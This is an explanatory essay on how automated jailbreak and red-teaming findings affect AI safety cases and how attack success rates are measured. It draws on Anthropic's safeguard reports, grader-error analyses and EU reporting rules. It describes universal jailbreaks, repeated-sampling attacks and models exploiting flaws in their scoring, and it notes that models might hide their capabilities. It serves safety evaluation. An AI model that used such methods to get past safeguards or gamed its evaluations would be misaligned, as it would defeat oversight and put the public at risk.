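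A finding in December did concern systems in use. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they promptly told the US government and are moving their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They expect others to make similar discoveries, so they don't treat the need for an unreleased model as much protection.

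That principle can also work in the system's favour. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, wrote in July that this was an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is just now choosing new ones. If the new schemes survive, people will have good reason to trust them. Developers of AI systems can reason the same way, but only if they also accept the failures. If a company cites a million failed automated attacks as evidence that its model is safe, it can't dismiss a successful one on the grounds that a machine found it.

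Cryptographers have an easier time checking their results. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green points out that anyone can run the code for a complete attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. A small speed-up like the AES result is much harder to confirm, and even with a computer-checked proof, an expert has to check that it proves the right statement. Most jailbreaks are closer to the AES case, because someone has to judge whether the answer was dangerous.

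The comparison fits safeguards better than skills. A cipher exists to defeat people who are trying to break it, so any break bears on its purpose. Most image classifiers aren't built for that purpose. Cryptographers can also be strict because they often have something else to switch to. The newer standards rest on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses found this year. Go players have no such replacement, since even the program that Tseng and colleagues built on a different type of network lost to the ring attack.

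## What a found failure does to a safety case

Cryptographers can record a weakness in a cipher and still tell its users that they are safe. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot needs a way to do the same, because automated testing will nearly always find some failure. One way is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The effect of a found failure then depends on which part of the argument it contradicts.

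### Claims, arguments and evidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through an example about cyberattacks. The top claim is that releasing a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it. One is that the system would not help attackers carry out known kinds of attack, and the other is that it poses no risk of new kinds. The developer keeps dividing claims until evidence, such as a test score, can support each one directly. Arguments link evidence to claims, and narrow claims to broader ones.

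Each step relies on an assumption. A successful rehearsal of an emergency shutdown supports the claim that the company can take the system offline within a day, but only if the rehearsal resembles a real emergency. Barrett and colleagues want developers to write these assumptions down so that reviewers know where to look for problems. In their example, a reviewer could object that the company won't follow the procedure under pressure.

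They call any such reason for doubt a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. (They have a separate term, undermining, for doubts about the quality of the evidence, which also leave the claim open.)

A failure found by a machine can rebut a claim in a safety case, such as a developer's claim that no universal jailbreak gets past its filters. In 2025, Anthropic reported that American and British government testers had built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. After a finding like that, the developer has to fix the filters or narrow the claim.

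Now suppose the developer claims only that novices can't get past the filters, and cites a bug bounty as evidence. In one bounty on Anthropic's biological filters, according to 凤凰网, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil nearly always found more severe jailbreaks than people had. This shows that human testers miss jailbreaks that exist, so their lack of success is weaker evidence for the claim than it seemed. The claim may well be true, though, because Anvil's results don't show that a novice could do the same.

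More testing can restore support for a claim that someone has undercut. It can't rescue a claim that someone has rebutted.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could argue that safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. They assume that the model could give dangerous help without safeguards. The attackers they consider are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

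The developer first measures how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need, and paid testers try to get the answers. The developer records how many requests each tester has gotten answered after a given amount of time. When the system would have banned a tester, the developer tells them and adds time to their total, but lets them continue because a ban would interrupt the search. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

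The next step is to estimate how many attackers would persist for that long. Let p(t) be the chance that an attacker succeeds after working for time t. Safeguards delay the attacker, so

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests fulfilled, Q is the number an attacker would make per hour with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. An attacker who gets r answers has the same chance of success as with an unprotected model, but reaches it E(r) hours later, when many attackers will have given up. Expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the harm from a success, times the average of p(t) over how long attackers are willing to work. The developer subtracts the harm expected if the system did not exist and compares the difference with a threshold.

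Testing continues after release. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer has a fixed time, one month in the example, to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak appearing suddenly. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers needed time to use the help they got, so a one-month response would have been quick enough.

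### The same case with automated attacks

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Each year 100 people start an attempt. Each needs 50 answers, and getting them takes 100 hours of work with an unprotected model. Anyone who finishes has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and anyone who stops early causes none. Every 100 hours, half of those still working give up. Without the AI system, expected harm would be $5 million a year, and the developer will accept at most $50 million on top of that.

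With safeguards, each answer takes an extra 10 hours. Then an automated tool cuts those 10 hours a hundredfold, and every attacker gets it.

| | No safeguards | Safeguards, attacked by hand | Safeguards, attacked with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hours per answer | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Total hours needed | 100 | 600 | 105 |
| Attackers who persist | 50% | 1.6% | 48% |
| Expected harm per year | $500 million | $16 million | $483 million |
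| Added by the AI system | $495 million | $11 million | $478 million |
| Within the $50 million limit? | No | Yes | No |

The tool reverses the conclusion by lowering the measured effort, even though the number of attackers, their patience, the harm they could do and the developer's limit all stay the same. A hundredfold cut in effort is plausible, since Anvil's lead over human experts in reaching a first leak of hidden reasoning was larger than that.

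With these numbers, the added harm passes $50 million once about one attacker in 12 has the tool. Banning accounts reduces the harm but still leaves it above $50 million. If attackers spend 2 of the 10 extra hours replacing banned accounts and the tool speeds up only the other 8, an attempt takes 204 hours, about 24 percent of attackers persist, and the system adds $238 million in harm a year.

The developer also has less time to respond. An attacker who works 10 hours a week would need 60 weeks to finish by hand but about 10 with the tool. A fix within a month would still stop that attacker if they had just started, but it would come too late to stop one who works 40 hours a week and finishes in under three weeks.

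One claim in Clymer and colleagues' case is that the testers are, on average, more competent than novice attackers and at least as well resourced. A tool that novices can get and testers don't use undercuts that claim. The hours the testers recorded are still accurate, but they no longer set a lower limit on how long an attack takes. Giving the testers the tool and measuring again would fix this, and the method already lets them use any resource that novices could obtain.

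Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also warn that this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, because the developer may have no time to react.

### How Anthropic limited its claim

In May 2025, Anthropic published an argument of this kind, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, for models that might help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic read its own safety policy as requiring it to find the most likely ways its models could help someone get such a weapon and to put significant obstacles in the way. It explicitly rejected two stricter readings, that it must guard against every possible path and that its safeguards must be completely effective.

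Anthropic's main analysis covers attackers who need dozens of answers over weeks or months. They would need what Anthropic calls a highly effective universal jailbreak, one that works for most questions in the field and keeps the answers detailed and accurate. Anthropic "provisionally excluded" attackers who need only brief help, though it expects its filters to hinder them too. A program that extracts one dangerous answer therefore does not refute the main claim, unless that answer is all an attacker needs.

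Part of the evidence came from a public challenge on an earlier version of the filters. Of 339 people who got past them for the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

Anthropic allowed for some universal jailbreaks, but expected highly effective, publicly known ones to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Whether that holds depends on how fast people find jailbreaks and how fast the company fixes them. Suppose a fix takes 5 days and the next public jailbreak appears 40 days after the fix. A jailbreak is available for 5 days in every 45, or one day in nine. If automation cuts the 40 days a hundredfold, to about 10 hours, and fixes still take 5 days, one is available about 93 percent of the time.

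This calculation assumes that only attackers get the tool. If Anthropic runs the same search first, it can fix many of the weaknesses before anyone publishes them. Its evidence that fixes work is encouraging but narrow. The company retrained a filter on variations of the jailbreaks from the first half of a human testing campaign, and the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Both halves came from the same campaign, so attackers with a new method might do better. KataGo also learned to beat each adversary it trained against, but then lost to the next one.

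### 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak

In January 2026, Anthropic described a newer set of filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against them. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined in this test as an attack that gets the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most serious attack, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to more than five of them.

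Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in 1,700 hours is

e^(−1,700λ)

If testers like these found universal jailbreaks at an average rate higher than 3 per 1,700 hours, or about one per 567 hours, a 1,700-hour test would have had more than a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding none therefore supports the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is no higher than that.

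That limit is useful, but it is well above zero. Anthropic's bug bounty has averaged more than 100 active testers a month since May 2025. If each worked 10 hours a month (an invented figure), the limit would still allow nearly two universal jailbreaks a month.

The rate probably isn't constant either. In the public challenge, nobody answered all eight questions in less than 33 hours, presumably because it takes time to learn how the filters behave. If 170 people had each spent 10 hours on the new filters, they would have worked 1,700 hours in total, but none of them would have worked as long as the fastest successful tester in the earlier challenge. Fifty people working 34 hours each would have been a much harder test for the same total.

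Above all, the limit applies only to testers like those in the study. An earlier version of the filters went through a similar programme, with 569,000 queries, and again no jailbreak produced comparably detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme then used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for that version. The UK institute's automated search also broke an Anthropic safeguard that people had almost never defeated.

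Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, an announcement for general readers, reports "no universal jailbreak yet discovered" for the new filters. A safety case also needs the hours of testing and a description of the testers, because without them nobody can work out what rate of jailbreaks the result rules out.

### Arguments that a model can't do something

If a model is too weak to help with a dangerous task, it doesn't matter whether people can jailbreak it, and the developer may not need to rely on safeguards. Barrett and colleagues' cyberattack example is an inability argument of this kind, in which the claim holds "even absent safeguards".

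Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) uses both kinds of argument. It argues that the company's weaker models would give attackers little help even with full access. For stronger models, it relies on filters, monitoring and fixes. A jailbreak counts against the case for the stronger models but barely affects the case for the weaker ones, which already assumes that attackers can get any help the model can give.

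The threat to an inability argument is better elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers might give it tools, write better prompts, retrain it or let it try more often. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 2 percent of attempts. Ten attempts have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one success, and 500 are almost certain to. An automated adversary can make those attempts with little effort and learn from the failures, so a developer who tested the model ten times has poor evidence that it can't do the task.

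The margin between a model's score and a safety threshold can be small. In one of Anthropic's virology tests, a score of 0.8 is the threshold for requiring stronger protection. Claude Haiku 4.5, which has the lighter protection, scored 0.76. An elicitation method that raised its score by about 5 percent would bring it to the threshold. The test would then no longer support the claim that the model can't help someone make a weapon, though reaching the threshold on one test wouldn't prove that it can.

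That happened to Anthropic with a different claim, that its models can't yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. The company could rule out that ability if a model scored below 0.6 on an automated set of research tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic kept the claim but had to rely more on other evidence, including a survey of 16 technical staff, none of whom thought better tools would probably let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company acknowledged that the claim was getting harder to support with concrete tests.

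Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes another claim about inability, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. If a model is good at hiding what it can do, other tests of inability are also less reliable.

### Which failures a developer has to answer

Barrett and colleagues assess safety cases with Assurance 2.0, a method that requires a developer either to refute each defeater (a doubt about a claim) or to accept it openly as a remaining risk. Until the developer does so, the affected claim is unsupported, and so is every claim above it, including the top-level claim. In its 2025 argument, Anthropic takes a narrower view, that it owes strong protection only against the threats it judged most likely.

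There are practical reasons for Anthropic's position. No safeguard stops everything, and the top claim in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case is that expected harm stays below a threshold, which can hold despite many individual failures. If every jailbreak blocked a release, developers would have a reason to test less. Clymer and colleagues also worry that overly cautious evaluations would be "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

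The developer chooses the threat model but also wants to release the product. Barrett and colleagues describe this as motivated reasoning and recommend giving outsiders the explicit job of finding flaws. They cite a missile defence system for which an external review uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer said the team found the risk partly because they were not strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

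A failure can also become part of the threat model after someone finds it. Clymer and colleagues point out that people who mean no harm may discover and share jailbreaks that novices then use. The finder's skill therefore doesn't determine whether a failure is relevant, as the ring attack on KataGo showed.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Assurance 2.0 lets a developer answer a doubt by accepting the risk. It is reasonable to expect the developer to record an answer to every kind of failure, but to fix only those that could push the risk over the limit. An answer such as "This needs access that no customer has" may be enough, provided that someone rechecks it when access changes. An automated adversary may produce thousands of examples, but the developer can group those that exploit the same weakness and answer them together.

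### Putting a number on confidence

Small doubts add up quickly in a long argument. Barrett and colleagues examined one part of the cyberattack case, the claim that a company would detect a new kind of attack and take its system offline within seven days. This claim depends on seven judgements. If they are independent and all must hold, confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each. To be 95 percent confident in the claim, the company must be about 99.3 percent confident in each judgement, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

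Suppose an automated test then lowers confidence in one of the seven judgements to 80 percent. Confidence in the claim falls to about 77 percent, even though nobody has shown that any part of it is false. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3 percent confidence in most of these judgements, and the example covers only a small part of a full safety case.

The calculation can be too pessimistic because two safeguards may back each other up, so the claim holds if either one works. A more thorough case also scores worse because it has more parts. The developers of Assurance 2.0 put little weight on the absolute figures and use them mainly to compare arguments. In a survey of 19 safety practitioners cited by Barrett and colleagues, one viewed such numbers positively and 13 viewed them negatively.

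Developers can be more confident in a claim if they make it weaker. "This system poses no cyber risk" is harder to support than a claim that the chance of a given amount of damage is below a stated figure. The weaker claim can also still hold after a failure is found, as long as the failure doesn't raise the estimated chance above that figure.

### What Anthropic revised in 2026

In its February report, Anthropic revisited its forecast that publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten. It knew of none in the previous six months or more, so the forecast had held up. But jailbreaks found privately by its bug bounty and outside testers took longer to fix than it had hoped. That weakens the part of the safety case that depends on a quick response, which is also the part that automated search would strain most.

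The August report made larger changes. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. The report also disclosed the contractors' unfiltered access, which had lasted eleven months and had nothing to do with an automated attack. Any safety case that relies on filters must include the claim that they stay on. Clymer and colleagues support that claim partly by judging that nobody outside the developer is likely to be able to remove the filters, but in this case the developer itself had switched them off.

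## What a red-teaming report must state for its failures to count

A developer who has to address a failure in a safety case needs to know what the testers tried, how often they tried it, and who decided it had worked. Red-teaming reports often reduce all this to an attack success rate, and two similar rates can measure different things.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft liken comparing attack success rates to comparing survival rates in drug trials. Suppose 65 percent of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40 percent of patients on the old drug are alive after three. Both figures may be accurate, but they don't show that the new drug is better, because the second figure also counts deaths in the third year. Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate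 are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

Testers define an attack success rate by specifying what counts as success, which set of harmful requests they sample from, and what the attacker may do. The name is misleading because the figure is usually the share of requests on which an attack worked, not the share of attempts that worked, so extra tries on each request can raise it.

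### One reply or 392

Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their method succeeded on 89 percent of requests to a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31 percent for the optimised strings of Zou and colleagues. For their own method, Huang's team sampled 8 replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the Zou method, they sampled one reply per request.

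If each reply has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The same attack would score 98 percent if testers counted the best of 392 replies and 1 percent if they counted a single reply. The gap between 89 and 31 percent therefore doesn't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 replies per request at every setting. At nearly all settings, about 20 percent of single replies succeeded, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings made replies more random. A hypothetical example illustrates how this can happen. If a model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80, the success rate is 20 percent whether testers count one reply or the best of 49. If it instead has a 20 percent chance of complying with any request on each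 try, the single-reply rate is still 20 percent, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100 percent.

They also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, to the smallest Llama 2 chat model. With sampling set to be very random, the model complied at least once with 83 percent of the requests. Chu and colleagues (2024) had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about 50 tries each. The best scored 88 percent, and most scored below 60. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a jailbreak has to succeed more often than repeating the plain request before anyone can credit it with finding a weakness.

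Some of the requests in that test were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80 percent for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI's policy prohibits such uses. Of the ten requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that would clearly break the policy if the model complied, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly acceptable, so answering those two wasn't a failure.

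### Errors by the grader

Suppose that an attack really succeeds on a fraction α of requests. The judge recognises a fraction t of the real successes and wrongly accepts a fraction f of the failures. On average, the reported success rate will be

tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true failure rate of 50 percent. On the first system's replies, the judge recognises 76 percent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16 percent of unsuccessful ones as successes, so the reported failure rate is 46 percent. On the second system's replies, those figures are 90 and 30 percent, and the reported rate is 60 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on both systems, so a reader given only its overall accuracy could not tell that the judge's errors caused the difference between the reported rates.

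Counting failed attacks as successes distorts results more as systems improve. If an attack works 1 percent of the time, and the judge correctly identifies 90 percent of successes but also counts 5 percent of failed attacks as successes, the reported rate is 5.9 percent and about 85 percent of the reported successes are false. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge mislabels 1 percent of harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, there is a 98 percent chance that it will report at least one "success" among 392 harmless replies. An automated adversary that uses the judge's scores to guide its search may find the judge's weaknesses instead of the model's. The polite reply about befriending a cat, which a classifier rated as almost certainly toxic, may be an example.

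Changing the judge can even reverse which of two models looks more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) that succeeded on 24 percent of requests to Claude Haiku and 40 percent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. When ChatGPT judged the replies, the rates were 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, isolated this effect by keeping the attacks and replies fixed and changing only the grader. They used Garak, a popular program that runs ready-made attacks on a model and reports a success rate for each category of attack. Most of Garak's graders look for set words or patterns, such as common refusal phrases. The researchers had a language model grade the same replies, about 23,000 from three models. The two kinds of grader disagreed on more than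 5 percent of replies in 22 of 25 categories, and in six of those they disagreed on more than half.

Those figures don't show how much the success rates changed, because two graders can disagree about many replies and still count the same number of successes. Erez and colleagues estimate that a reported rate could be off by up to 33 percentage points, but an error that large would require every disagreement to go in the same direction.

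A third language model served as the reference for judging which grader was more accurate. It agreed with the first author's judgements on 93 percent of 200 replies. Measured against this reference, Garak's graders were right 72 percent of the time in the 22 unstable categories, and the language-model grader was right 89 percent of the time. But Garak's graders were more accurate in four of those categories, so testers need to check a grader separately on each kind of attack.

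Better graders can't settle every case, because some outcomes, such as stereotyping, are complex or contested. Feffer and colleagues (2024, cited in Chouldechova et al.) call these "dissentive risks". Testers have to say what they count as harmful before anyone can measure a grader's accuracy on these outcomes.

### Whether the answer was any use

A grader may correctly judge that a model complied but miss that its answer was wrong. How much this matters depends on the claim. A fluent but useless set of instructions refutes the claim that the model refuses such requests, but not the claim that it can't help anyone carry out the task.

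*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 154 replies from models that had chosen to give wrong answers to harmful requests instead of refusing. StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024 to deal with empty jailbreaks, accepted 95.5 percent of these replies as successful. An ordinary language-model judge accepted 57.8 percent. Wu's team built a grader that checks each step of an answer against web sources and then checks whether the steps are in a workable order, and it accepted 42.2 percent. Nobody confirmed that all 154 answers were wrong, so some of these acceptances may have been correct.

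Wu and colleagues also took 137 ordinary how-to guides and rearranged the steps so the instructions could no longer work, for instance by using something before making it. StrongREJECT rejected 1.5 percent of the rearranged guides it had accepted in their original order, and the new grader rejected 61 percent of those it had accepted.

On three of four public benchmarks, the new grader rejected between 22.1 and 51.0 percent of the sampled replies that the benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks. The true share of useless answers could be higher, since the grader accepts many deliberately wrong answers. It could be lower if the grader rejects correct answers that it can't confirm online.

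Jailbreaks can also make a model less accurate. Souly and colleagues, and Nikolić and colleagues (2025), established the idea of a "jailbreak tax", the accuracy a model loses when it has to work through a complicated jailbreak. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger models still lose accuracy this way. They asked several Claude models science questions, mostly about biology, with and without 28 jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7 percent. With the UK institute's automated attack, Opus 4.6 lost only 2 percent.

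These results don't conflict with Wu's, because Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, and a model that never knew the answer has no accuracy to lose. They also used multiple-choice questions and tried ten ways of asking, keeping the best result for each jailbreak and test. In a preliminary experiment on a longer task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 percent. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this loss in a safety case. Testers who want to refute a claim that a model can't do something dangerous still have to check that the answers they obtained are correct.

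### Searches that found nothing

A team that finds one jailbreak in fifty searches can publish the same example as a team that succeeds on its first search. Chouldechova and colleagues say their criticism doesn't apply to red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure exists, but a reader judging the system's robustness needs to know about the other 49 searches.

Published work often leaves out even simpler information. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that many definitions of attack success rate were ambiguous and that the code released with papers often omitted the calculation. Readers can rarely correct for this unless the testers kept very detailed records.

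### A study of Opus 4.8 and Fable

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which found Fable 5.1 easier to break than Fable 5, is useful to assess because it reports more than most red-team studies. An attacker model tried to get harmful answers to 7,826 requests. A scoring model flagged apparent successes, and five judge models from different companies re-examined them. A jailbreak counted only if at least four judges agreed. The strongest search succeeded on 8.52 percent of requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

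Franco kept every judge's verdict and shows how the results depend on the number of votes required. These figures combine two kinds of attack that all three models faced:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 (the study's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

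The voting rule alone changes the rate for Opus 4.8 by a factor of more than seven. Opus 4.8 looks the least robust of the three if one vote is enough, but Fable 5.1 looks the least robust if three or more are needed. Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule, so that finding is much more reliable.

Going from four votes to five divides the rate by 4.2 for Opus 4.8 but by only 2.0 for Fable 5.1, although Franco writes that it cuts every model's rate by a similar factor. One judge confirmed only 20 percent of the flagged replies, while the others confirmed 58 to 67 percent, so a unanimous vote depends largely on that one judge. An earlier version of the study had the opposite problem, because one of its three judges confirmed practically everything.

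Franco's success rates for different kinds of attack have the same weakness as Huang's comparison. Persuasion succeeded on 3.00 percent of requests to Opus 4.8, but each attempt was a single message, while each attempt by the strongest search was a series of messages adjusted to the model's replies. Another method could send up to 96 messages per request. Franco gives no success rate for repeating the plain request that many times, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from better messages and how much from extra tries.

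The judges saw only the replies that the scoring model flagged, so the study leaves out any success that the scoring model missed. Franco also changed the scoring model for the search on Fable 5.1. The judges confirmed 93.8 percent of the new model's flags, compared with 59.9 percent in the same search on Fable 5. The new scoring model may have been stricter, in which case it probably missed more real successes. Franco also used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, and warns that the direction of the difference between the two Fable models is more reliable than its size.

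Franco did not simulate the filters and monitoring around a model in a finished product, so the results mainly show how well the models resist on their own. The total also counts every success equally, though the requests range from malware and child exploitation to medical, legal and financial advice.

### How bad a jailbreak is

In July 2026, Anthropic drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, after a dispute over a jailbreak had led the US government to restrict the company's newest models. Anthropic is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, according to Quartz (2026). The draft covers only cyberattacks and has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

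Anthropic bases a jailbreak's level on four scores. "Capability gain" is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, and "breadth" is how many different tasks it works on. "Ease of weaponization" is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and "discoverability" is how easily an attacker could get the technique. The rater adds the scores to get a level, then may raise it but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of its other scores.

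A jailbreak's severity level can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be level 0. Testers therefore need to date their severity ratings and say which tools they compared the model with.

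If only a machine has found a jailbreak, that directly affects just one of the four scores, discoverability. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero, and one that is public gets the full score. On a similar scale for Go, the ring attack on KataGo would have gone from the bottom to the top when Wang and colleagues published it. The score helps a developer decide what to fix first, but not whether the developer's claim about the system is true.

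### Guidance for outside testers

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks testers to first state which of three kinds of claim they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how it compares with other models, or how well its safeguards hold. To find a model's best performance, they should give it the strongest tools and set-up that a capable user could plausibly have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should match the attacker they are concerned with, because a budget smaller than that attacker's would understate the danger and a larger one would overstate it.

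Under the guidance, a report should also state the number of attempts, the cost and, where possible, the expected cost of each success. If an attack works once in 100 tries and each try costs $2, a success costs about $200 on average. Most attackers can easily afford that, so the 1 percent success rate on its own may be falsely reassuring.

Testers should also look for successes in which the model exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring. OpenAI cites an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, which estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time the task would take a person. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours after METR disqualified successes of this kind. Testers need to make the same kind of check when an adversary's successes seem to show that a safeguard has failed.

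OpenAI's list of what a report should contain omits severity and retesting after a fix. Official guidance on red-teaming is even more limited. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, draws on work by ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, but leaves red-teaming out of its scope. It does recommend checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample, and that advice applies equally well to jailbreaks.

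### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". According to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the EU's AI Office has had the power since August 2, 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

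The European Commission (2025) gives the details in a code of practice. CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, so developers may show compliance in other ways. Developers who sign it agree to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaking. The code sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so one successful jailbreak doesn't automatically put a developer in breach.

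Before releasing a model, signatories must give the AI Office a report containing all test results relevant to the most serious risks. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored each test, what access and resources the testers had, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with people's. The results should include failed searches as well as successful ones. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. It could state in advance that one such condition is the discovery of an automated jailbreak that takes few resources to find.

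*Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that an appendix on test quality requires testing methods that match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that tests must be reproducible and their results valid both within the test and outside it.

The code also calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. That is too few to check a grader's work when successes are rare. If an attack succeeds 5 percent of the time, five random samples will contain no successes about 77 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it usually should for red-teaming.

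### What a report needs

No single rule or guideline covers everything a reader needs to know to decide what a failure counts against. The last column shows how much of this information Franco's study provides.

| What to state | What a reader can infer from it | Franco's study |
|---|---|---|
| The claim tested | Whether one success refutes the claim, or only a high enough rate would | Stated |
| Access, and the safeguards in force | Which attackers and which product the result applies to | Ordinary text access, without a product's full protections |
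| Budget | Who could afford to find the failure | Limits on each search, but no cost |
| Attempts per request | Whether the rate is comparable with another test's | Maximum settings, but no plain-request baseline |
| The grader and its errors | How many of the successes are likely to be real | Every voting rule, but no large human check |
| Failed searches | How hard the failure was to find | Included, along with unfinished campaigns |
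| Transfer | Whether the failure counts against other systems too | Successful prompts not retried on the other models |
| A human baseline | Whether people would find the failure, or make the same mistake | None |
| Severity | Whether the failure could push the risk over the developer's limit | Type of harm only |
| A retest after a fix, using a new search | Whether the fix stops more than the original attack | None |
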